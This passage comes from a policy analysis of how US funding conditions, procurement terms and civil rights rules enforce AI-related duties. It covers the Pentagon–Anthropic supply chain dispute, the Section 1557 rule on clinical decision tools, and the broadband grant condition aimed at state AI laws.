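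Even so, Decker, Craig and Koza knew about the gaps from their jobs, so nobody had to wait for a breach, as regulators did with Illuminate. Misuse of an AI system is often invisible from outside, so a law that rewards insiders is a good fit. The process is still slow, since one suit took about two years to settle and the other about three.

### The Civil Rights Fraud Initiative

An administration can also use the Act to pursue new priorities without new legislation. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to require, in every contract and grant, that recipients certify they run no diversity programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law and agree that compliance with that law is material to payment. In May 2025 the Justice Department launched the Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to pursue recipients that knowingly break civil rights laws.

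The first settlement came eleven months later, in April 2026. IBM paid $17,077,043 to resolve allegations about its diversity practices, according to BCLP's *No Longer Abstract* (2026). Ward & Berry's *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement Secured Under its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (2026) reports that the government said IBM had falsely certified compliance with the anti-discrimination terms of its federal contracts. IBM received credit for cooperating and for ending or changing some of its programs. Because the company settled, no court decided whether those programs had broken the law.

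The materiality term is meant to establish in advance that violations are material under *Escobar*. It should help the government, but courts do not treat such a label as decisive, so it will carry less weight if agencies keep paying recipients they believe to be in violation.

Vague duties also make it harder to prove that a recipient knowingly made a false certification. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a defendant's own beliefs determine whether it acted knowingly. A university that sincerely thinks its scholarship program is lawful therefore has a defense even if a court later disagrees. A recipient required to use AI "responsibly" could raise the same defense, but one that had promised that a teacher would check every grade could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

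### The challenge to insider suits

Suits brought by insiders supplied roughly three quarters of the money the government recovered in 2025, but it is unclear whether the Constitution allows them. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed one such suit, *Zafirov*, ruling that an insider who sues for the government exercises an officer's power without being properly appointed.

On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit unanimously set that ruling aside. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the judges agreed with several other appeals courts that insiders are not officers. They sent two further arguments back to the Florida court. Both are based on the idea that the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce the law, so Congress cannot give that power to private people.

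The Supreme Court may consider whether insider suits are constitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that they are in a "constitutional twilight zone", and Seyfarth notes that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wanted the Court to consider the issue in a suitable case. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes two other appeals that raise it.

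If the challengers won, the Justice Department could still sue under the Act, but employees would lose the right to bring a case that officials do not want. The remedy would then depend on the government's priorities, as a funding cutoff does. An AI rule should therefore not rely on insiders alone for enforcement.

### What federal agencies write into AI contracts

The government also sets duties for AI companies when it buys from them. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they follow two principles. The models must give truthful answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, sent agencies a memo on writing these principles into contracts.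 In the memo, the office also told agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as the rules on acceptable use, and to give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

Under the July order, a vendor must pay the cost of decommissioning the system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time.

That term eases the enforcer's dilemma. Suppose a chatbot's biased answers do $100,000 worth of harm to an agency's work, and removing it would cost $300,000. Without the term, the agency would lose money by enforcing the contract and would probably keep the chatbot. With it, the vendor would pay the $300,000, so the agency could believably threaten to drop the chatbot. School districts' standard vendor agreement has no comparable term.

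Testing compliance with the principles is much harder than applying the remedy. Two officials can read the same answer about immigration and disagree on whether it is neutral. A vendor facing a large removal bill would have a strong reason to contest a finding that it had violated the principles.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, proposed a standard AI clause. Vendors would have to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and could not use government data to train models for other customers. A vendor would also be responsible for decommissioning costs if its system violated the principles.

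The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had already gone further. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract to buy AI services.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The "any lawful use" term led to a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In July 2025, Anthropic had won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude.

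That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not consider Claude safe for either purpose. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

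When a supplier rejects a contract term, a buyer usually goes to another supplier. The government did much more, and its measures had different results in court.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The Pentagon's own purchases | Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do this |
| Trump's order of February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies | Unlawful, according to the California court |
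| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Supply chain risk label under a 2010 law | Purchases for national security systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Supply chain risk label under a 2018 law | Military use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, with a request for rehearing pending in mid-November |

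Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures.

### What the courts said

The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Under the 2010 law, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

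Lin also cited officials' behavior. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security three days before he called it a danger. On March 4, after the formal designation, an under secretary emailed the company about a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the restrictions had been in place for two years, that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance during that time, and that no mention of a supply chain risk appeared in the records until the dispute became public.

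The D.C. Circuit heard the separate challenge to the label under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the label after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the order, in which the court attributed the label to Anthropic's refusal to accept the terms. Lin later attributed it to the company's public criticism.

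On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that he considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

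Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, and a fair reason to keep Claude out of the products that contractors build for the military, where the same dependence would arise. It cannot justify forbidding those contractors to use Claude in unrelated business. The Justice Department itself told Lin that the label under the 2010 law did not cover such use, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

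Critics of the D.C. ruling focus on how the majority read the 2018 law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision, while Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

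The threat to Anthropic was credible, since the government carried it out on the day the deadline expired. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, so a break would harm the Pentagon less than a funding cutoff harms a school's pupils. But Anthropic had refused a new term, and the government did not base the label on a breach of the existing agreement. Such a sanction pushes other suppliers to accept the buyer's demands, and a buyer could use it as easily to remove a safeguard from an AI contract as to enforce one.

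It may also discourage companies from bidding. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling has made contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Before signing a contract, a company can budget for decommissioning costs but not for a penalty that depends on how an official reacts to its negotiating position.

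## The health care rule on AI decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in hospitals and other health programs that receive federal funds. In 2024 HHS applied that ban to the tools, including AI, that help doctors and nurses make decisions (45 CFR 92.210). Recipients had until May 1, 2025 to comply.

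The duty extends beyond hospitals to any provider that takes Medicare payments and to health insurers that receive federal money (DLA Piper, 2024).

### What the rule requires

The regulation, published in the Federal Register (2024), bans discrimination through the use of "patient care decision support tools". It also requires recipients to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that have inputs measuring race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

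The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, whether or not they are automated. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, formulas, calculators, risk assessments and the software that insurers use to review whether care is necessary. The rule would have covered the old formula for kidney function, which medical societies replaced in 2021. That formula rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test results, which could delay their placement on a transplant list.

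The rule's definition does not cover software for billing, scheduling or staffing. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that the definition leaves out many tools used in health care, and that HHS asked for comments on whether to extend it.

The rule also has a gap for tools it covers. Suppose a hospital decides who needs extra care using a score that predicts patients' future medical costs. If Black patients have received less treatment than equally sick white patients, the score will rate them as healthier, even though race is not one of its inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that score, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the problem. DLA Piper notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which accounts for much of the bias in health care AI.

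### What counts as a reasonable effort

In a January 2025 letter, HHS described the duty as ongoing and did not prescribe the steps a recipient must take. It had been more specific in the preamble to the rule, which lists four things that the department's Office for Civil Rights may consider:

- the recipient's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customized it
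- whether the developer had warned it of possible discrimination, or it had found out for itself that the tool used one of the listed traits
- whether it has a process for evaluating its tools

A large hospital with its own data scientists has to do more than a rural clinic with two doctors. HHS also said it would look harder at some inputs than others. It treats race as highly suspect, while age more often has a sound clinical purpose.

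If a recipient doesn't know a tool's inputs but has reason to believe that the tool uses one of the listed traits, HHS expects the recipient to check public sources or ask the developer. Many recipients may then struggle to judge whether the tool treats patients fairly. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that health care organizations have asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools.

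### A hospital buys a sepsis model

Suppose a 400-bed hospital buys a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model reads vital signs, lab results, age and sex. It supports a clinical decision and uses two of the listed traits, so both duties apply. Both duties will also apply to many other risk scores, because age and sex are common inputs.

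The rule leaves the method to the hospital, but a careful one could work through these steps.

| Step | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| Add the model to a list of decision tools | What it does, who uses it and what its inputs are |
| Ask the developer how it performs for different groups | The request and the answer |
| Test it on the hospital's own past patients | The method, date and results |
| Decide what to change | The options, the reasons and who approved the decision |
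| Train the nurses who see the warnings | The material and the attendance list |
| Test again after updates or complaints | The new results and any complaints |

The test might go like this, with invented numbers. Last year 500 patients developed sepsis. The model would have flagged 160 of the 200 who were under 65, or 80 percent, but only 180 of the 300 older patients, or 60 percent. If it had flagged older patients at the same rate as younger ones, it would have flagged another 60. One possible cause of the gap is that older people with serious infections often have no fever.

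The hospital could lower the warning threshold for patients over 65. If that caught 45 of the 60 and produced 900 more false alarms a year, nurses would handle two or three extra alarms a day. The hospital could instead keep the threshold and teach nurses that the absence of a warning is less reassuring for an older patient. Either choice should be defensible as a reasonable effort if the hospital recorded its reasons. Doing nothing after seeing the results would be much harder to defend.

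A gap between racial groups would be harder to fix, because a separate threshold for Black patients would itself use race to decide care. The hospital would do better to look for the cause, such as a lab test that some patients receive later than others, or to replace the model.

The developer's cooperation matters at the second step. HHS has separate rules for developers of certified health software, while Section 1557 binds those who use the tools, according to Hogan Lovells. In October 2026 the department eased the certification rules but stopped short of the overhaul it had first proposed (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). A hospital is therefore safer if its purchase contract requires the developer to supply the information needed for this step. If the developer refuses, the hospital is still responsible for how it uses the model. McDermott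 Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) advises recipients to document their efforts.

### Complaints, voluntary compliance and cutoffs

The office that enforces HIPAA also enforces Section 1557, but without HIPAA's fines. Congress gave Section 1557 the enforcement methods of four older civil rights laws, including Title VI. A patient can complain to the office, normally within 180 days, or the office can open a review itself. If it finds a violation, it first seeks voluntary compliance. If that fails, it can begin Title VI's slow procedure for cutting off funding or refer the case to the Justice Department, which can sue.

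In the spring of 2020, the office reviewed one kind of decision tool, an Alabama plan for rationing ventilators in an emergency. The plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates. The state agreed to take the plan down and not use it, and the office closed the case within weeks without taking away any money. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reports that the office was also examining clinical algorithms in its Section 1557 audits and investigations before the 2024 rule.

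Alabama's plan was public, but a hospital can skip its testing without anyone outside noticing. Suppose testing all its tools would cost $300,000. If the hospital does nothing and the office investigates, the likely result is an agreement to do the testing, so the hospital pays the $300,000 later, plus its lawyers' fees. If nobody investigates, it pays nothing. FERPA has the same weakness, since a school can wait for a findings letter before it complies.

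HHS has one stronger option. Its civil rights office can require a recipient that has discriminated to make up for the effects. The hospital might have to review the records of patients who missed care because of a biased score and offer them that care, which could cost more than the testing.

Cutting off federal funding is no easier under this rule than under FERPA. Few hospitals could easily survive without Medicare and Medicaid payments, and if one closed, the patients who lost their hospital would include those the rule protects.

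A whistleblower might also be able to enforce the rule through the False Claims Act. Recipients must assure HHS that they will comply with the Section 1557 rule, so a hospital that signed the assurance and never looked at its tools could face a claim. But a hospital that had made some effort could say it sincerely believed the effort was reasonable, and the whistleblower would have to show that the duty affects payment.

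### What patients can sue over

Patients can sue under Section 1557, while families cannot sue under FERPA. Jane Cummings sued under Section 1557 after a physical therapy practice refused her an interpreter, and the court in her case ruled out damages for emotional distress. The dispute is over what a patient must prove.

A policy has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Section 1557 bans race discrimination by reference to Title VI, so many courts have applied the same limit to race discrimination claims under Section 1557. In 2015, a federal judge in Minnesota suggested that Congress had instead created a new claim with one standard for every kind of discrimination, but other judges have disagreed.

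Courts also disagree about disability claims. The Harvard health law center CHLPI (2025) describes a suit against the pharmacy company CVS by people with HIV, who argued that their insurance plan's requirement to use mail-order pharmacies put them at a disadvantage. The Ninth Circuit let their disability claim proceed in 2020, a year after the Sixth Circuit rejected a disparate impact claim in a similar case. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the CVS case, but the company withdrew its appeal in 2021 before argument.

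A patient therefore has a stronger case against a tool that uses race directly than against one that only produces unequal results. The patient probably cannot sue a hospital just for failing to list or test its tools, because the statute forbids discrimination but only the regulation contains those duties. Under *Sandoval*, a private suit cannot enforce a regulation that goes beyond what the statute forbids.

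A patient whose sepsis went unnoticed may do better with a malpractice claim under state law, which requires proof of careless treatment but not of discrimination.

### The rule in December 2026

The AI provision, 45 CFR 92.210, is still in force. Courts have blocked other parts of the 2024 rule, mainly those that treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. A federal court in Mississippi struck those down in October 2025. In June 2026, HHS listed every affected provision in the Federal Register (2026). The AI provision is not among them, and HHS confirmed that the unaffected provisions "remain in force". In a press release, HHS promised to keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex.

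HHS probably weakened the rule's ban on race discrimination in July 2026, when it ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, effective immediately. Its civil rights office will now consider statistical gaps only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, which represents providers of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But the Section 1557 rule incorporates the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so the change most likely removes disparate impact liability from that rule too.

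This matters most for the cost-based score. Race is not an input, so the duty to identify the tool does not apply, and unequal results alone would no longer be enough for the office to find race discrimination. The kidney formula, by contrast, used race openly. HHS defended the July change as a way to stop pressuring hospitals to sort people by race, which is, if anything, an argument against such formulas. The change does not deal with age, so it does not affect the sepsis model's problem with older patients.

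HHS may also rewrite the Section 1557 rule. Its July 2026 regulatory agenda includes a new proposal, which the Center for Reproductive Rights expects to change the language on sex discrimination (*Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026). HHS does not appear to have published the proposal by early December, and it is unclear whether it would affect decision tools.

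A recipient could also challenge the provision in court. The Mississippi judge held that HHS had exceeded its authority on gender identity, and a hospital might argue that a ban on discrimination does not clearly include a duty to search its software. The clear-notice rule would help the hospital, especially in the Fifth Circuit, which does not let a later regulation fix an ambiguity in a statute. HHS could reply that Congress expressly let it issue regulations to implement Section 1557, and that a hospital can hardly avoid discriminating through a tool it has never examined. The ban would probably survive a challenge more easily than the duty to search.

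It is unclear whether anyone has relied on the AI provision in a complaint or lawsuit. The department's June notice and press release mention no case about a decision tool, and a Section 1557 finding that HHS (2026) announced in September concerned admissions to Duke University's medical school. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because a complaint can stay out of public view until the office resolves it. A patient's complaint about an algorithm would also compete for attention with many others, since HHS expects about 47,000 civil rights and privacy complaint forms a year, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Refines Civil Rights Health Complaint Forms*.

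### Compared with student privacy law

FERPA's main duty is clearer than the health care rule's. A school that releases a pupil's file without consent has broken FERPA unless an exception applies. Under the health care rule, the same amount of testing may be enough for one hospital but not for a larger one. Still, "reasonable efforts" has a fairly firm minimum. A large hospital that cannot produce a list of its decision tools 19 months after the deadline will struggle to show that it made any. An investigator could check for a list in an afternoon, whereas finding a "policy or practice" under FERPA can mean reconstructing years of disclosures.

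Violations are harder for outsiders to detect under the health care rule. The mother whose son's disciplinary file went to another family could hear about it from them. A patient whom the sepsis model missed does not know that the model exists, let alone how often it misses people of the same age. Hospitals must report privacy breaches to HHS, but they do not have to report biased tools. The people who can see the problem work for the hospital or the developer. The rule partly makes up for this by requiring hospitals to look for problems, which FERPA does not require of schools. Testing creates evidence that someone could later use against the hospital, but refusing to test violates the rule.

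Once someone has found a breach, more people can act on it under Section 1557 than under FERPA, which only the government can enforce. Even if the administration has other priorities, a patient can sue under Section 1557 over discrimination, though probably not over missing paperwork. The patient's lawyer could then demand the hospital's test results, while a family that complains under FERPA has no comparable power.

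## Broadband grants and state AI laws

Section 1557 requires recipients of federal health money to take more care with AI. In December 2025 President Trump used a funding condition for the opposite purpose, threatening to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws he considered too strict. A year later, his administration does not appear to have named those states, and no report shows that any state has lost money over an AI law.

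### The broadband program

In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) and gave it $42.45 billion to connect homes and businesses that lacked high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divides the money among 56 states and territories. Each identifies the locations that need service, invites internet companies to bid for the work, and sends NTIA a plan for approval. By August 2025, no money had gone to construction projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025).

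States can spend money left over after construction on related purposes, such as helping people buy computers or learn to use the internet. Officials call this non-deployment money. Many states expected to have little or none, according to *New BEAD*, a post on the telecom consultant's blog POTs and PANs.

In June 2025, the Trump administration rewrote the BEAD program's terms under the name "Benefit of the Bargain". NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) blamed the Biden administration's requirements for the lack of construction. States had to hold new bidding rounds that favored the cheapest technology over fiber optic cable. The notice also canceled the non-deployment uses that NTIA had already approved, as TIA's *Understanding the New BEAD Rules* explains. Construction plans became so much cheaper that NTIA expected $21 billion to remain, about half the program's budget and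 an average of $375 million per state or territory.

### The moratorium that the Senate removed

The first attempt to stop states from regulating AI was part of a large tax and spending bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Its exceptions included one for general laws that treat AI like other technology. The ban did not involve broadband and would have applied whether or not a state took federal money, so it was a direct command based on Congress's power over interstate commerce.

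Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but lets senators challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. His version added $500 million to BEAD and required states that took the money to pause their AI laws.

Senators disagreed about how much money the condition put at risk. Cruz said it covered only the new $500 million, an average of about $9 million per state. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording could reach the whole program, which would have raised the average to about $758 million. Few states would give up that much to keep their laws, though a state could easily give up $9 million.

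Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws, including those on children's online safety. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But the vote shows that supporters of the pause asked Congress for the condition and did not get it.

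### The December 2025 order

Trump tried to create a similar condition without Congress through an executive order he signed on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register, required the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. The order named one example, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that put people at a disadvantage because of traits such as race or sex.

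NTIA had the same 90 days to issue a notice making the listed states ineligible for non-deployment money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order did not restrict construction money. It also included no way for a listed state to regain eligibility, though NTIA could presumably provide one. A threat meant to change a state's law works better if the state knows how to regain eligibility.

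Trump's order also told agencies to review their discretionary grants, which they award by choice instead of by a statutory formula. Agencies had to decide whether they could require a state either to have no conflicting AI law or to promise not to enforce one while the grant lasted. The order set no deadline for this review.

Suppose a state takes a three-year grant of $2 million and promises not to enforce its law on AI in hiring. During those years, its attorney general could not sue a company that broke the law. But if the law gave job applicants a private right of action, they could still sue, because the promise binds only the state. A state might therefore protect a law from this condition by letting injured people enforce it, as California did with its chatbot law.

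Trump argued that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and slow the United States in its race with other countries. He also argued that some state laws force ideological bias into AI models or regulate conduct in other states, and that he had to act until Congress set a national standard. Many states disagreed, and not only Democratic ones. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications* reports that 22 states, including Arizona, Tennessee and Utah, and the District of Columbia asked the Federal Communications Commission not to override state AI laws.

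### What happened next

The Justice Department met its deadline, but the Commerce Department did not.

| Task | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| NTIA notice on states' eligibility for non-deployment money | March 11, 2026 | Apparently not issued |
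| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that alter AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed version in July |

On March 6, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments on how states should spend the money. On April 22, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised the spending guidance within two months (Community Networks, *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'*, 2026). In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that neither the list nor the notice had appeared. On June 30, Roth told a House subcommittee that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship," but that NTIA had made "no final decision" about the AI condition (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026).

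NTIA finally released a notice on September 3, but it dealt with construction. States could use some of the leftover money to connect locations that earlier rounds had missed, and NTIA left other uses to later guidance. That guidance would still have to specify which states could not have the money because of their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). The next day, NTIA said the guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

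According to Broadband Breakfast, the reason given for the delay in the September 3 notice was that most states were still working on final grant agreements and NTIA wanted everyone to stay focused on universal coverage. The new round could keep states busy until about August 2027. They received their lists of locations around November 12, and the round allows up to 97 days to settle the list, 90 days for bidding and 90 days for NTIA's approval.

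Every state is still waiting for its non-deployment money, including those with no AI laws, so NTIA has not had to refuse any particular state. This probably also explains why no lawsuit over the condition has surfaced. A state would struggle to show a court that it had been harmed by a list that does not exist. California, by contrast, could challenge the FERPA threat because the Education Department had sent it a findings letter with a deadline.

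The enforcer's dilemma does not explain the delay, because the AI condition would protect technology companies, while cutting off funding would hurt people who need computers or training.

The politics are harder. Republican senators from rural states want the money spent. Deb Fischer of Nebraska hopes to use some of it for farm technology, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). In September, Susan Collins of Maine, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and four colleagues signed a letter asking for the guidance. But a list of onerous laws also has support in Congress. Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, wrote to Lutnick in February to complain about their own states' AI laws. Their letter supports Pasachoff's point that politicians do not always side with the recipient.

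### Did Congress authorize the condition?

The administration's case is weakest here. McGrail (2026) points out in *Lawfare* that the broadband statute never mentions AI and argues that it does not clearly let NTIA impose the condition. Congresswoman Doris Matsui of California likewise told Roth that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI."

The administration can reply that the statute gives NTIA discretion to approve other uses of the money that it considers necessary to meet the program's goals. But deciding what states may buy is different from deciding which states get funding. NTIA could refuse to pay for tablets because it thinks they are poor value, but whether a state regulates hiring software has nothing to do with how it would spend the money.

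The states can also cite the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. The vote is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2021, and courts are usually wary of reading much into a failed proposal. But it makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given NTIA this power, since Cruz would then have had little reason to propose a new provision.

The phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" gives the government some protection, since NTIA could decide that the law allows no such condition. The phrase may not protect a notice that does exclude states. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a Trump order with similar wording because Congress had not authorized its condition, which was to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration agents.

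### Clear notice, relatedness and coercion

Under the clear-notice rule, states would have to know the condition before they accept the money. They joined BEAD years before the order, and NTIA announced their shares in 2023. The states can argue that the AI condition changes a bargain they already made. NTIA can answer that it has not yet approved any new non-deployment uses, so a state that takes this money after seeing the list would know the terms.

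That answer works only if NTIA publishes the list of onerous laws first. A state can't easily tell from the word "onerous" whether its law qualifies, and courts would already refuse to enforce a law that forces disclosure in violation of the Constitution. The Commerce Department would be deciding for itself which laws are unconstitutional.

States may respond to AI conditions as California did to other terms of its BEAD grant. In November 2026 it accepted the grant but objected to conditions that threatened two state rules. One stops internet companies from blocking or slowing particular websites, and the other requires phone companies to serve everyone in their area. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion because they feared the conditions would override state rules.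 Accepting under protest kept the network funding but weakened any later claim that the conditions surprised California. A state that accepted a grant while protesting conditions tied to a published list of AI laws would weaken its claim in the same way.

The order also told NTIA to relate the condition to broadband by describing how conflicting AI laws could undermine the new networks and the growth of AI services that depend on fast connections. There is some connection, because AI users need good internet access, and their demand could help pay for rural networks. But a Colorado rule about AI in hiring does not make it harder to lay cable to a farm. The drinking age in *South Dakota v. Dole* had a closer connection, since young people who drove to another state to drink used the highways the money paid for.

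The states could not rely on this argument alone, although it has been more successful against conditions that an agency added, as NTIA would have done here.

Coercion is the states' weakest argument. A state's average share of the leftover money, $375 million, is about 1 percent of a $35 billion state budget, and the state would receive it only once. Even if NTIA had threatened all of California's $1.4 billion, that would have been less than half a percent of the state's budget, far below the share at stake in the Medicaid case. The argument would be stronger if many agencies attached the AI condition to their discretionary grants at once, because a court might add up the amounts.

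### States kept passing AI laws

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI developers, just over a week after Trump's order. Illinois followed in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with such laws, including California. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. In December, a technology trade group described a further expansion over the year (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

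Levy also found that lawmakers were writing narrower bills than before. The threat could explain this, but he attributes it to governors who had blocked broader bills for fear of harming the industry. California's governor vetoed the best-known of those bills in September 2024, more than a year before the order.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado is the best candidate for a state that gave in. Its 2024 law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The state had repealed the law by July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

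Colorado's legislature had doubts about its AI law before the broadband threat, and in August 2025 it postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. Within days, the state's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend deadlines in the case, and a judge put enforcement on hold (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

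Before the replacement bill passed, Rocky Mountain Voice reported that it would require companies to tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision, explain a refusal within 30 days and let people ask for a human review. Companies would have 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties. The rules would start in January 2027.

Colorado therefore changed its law under pressure from a lawsuit, and the broadband money was at most one reason among several. The change would be much stronger evidence that the funding threat worked if there had been no lawsuit. The Justice Department used the same approach in Minnesota in August, when it backed xAI's challenge to a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The federal government can use a lawsuit to stop a state law even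 when it has no grant that the state wants.

### How strong the threat was

The threat's effect also depended on whether states expected to receive the money at all. A state loses something by keeping its AI law only if repealing it would improve its chance of being paid:

**cost of keeping the law = money at stake × (chance of payment without the law − chance of payment with it)**

If a state due the average share of $375 million puts its chance of payment at 60 percent if it repeals its AI law and 30 percent if it doesn't, it would expect to lose $112.5 million by keeping the law. If it thinks NTIA will probably keep the money either way and puts the chances at 20 and 15 percent, the expected loss falls to about $19 million.

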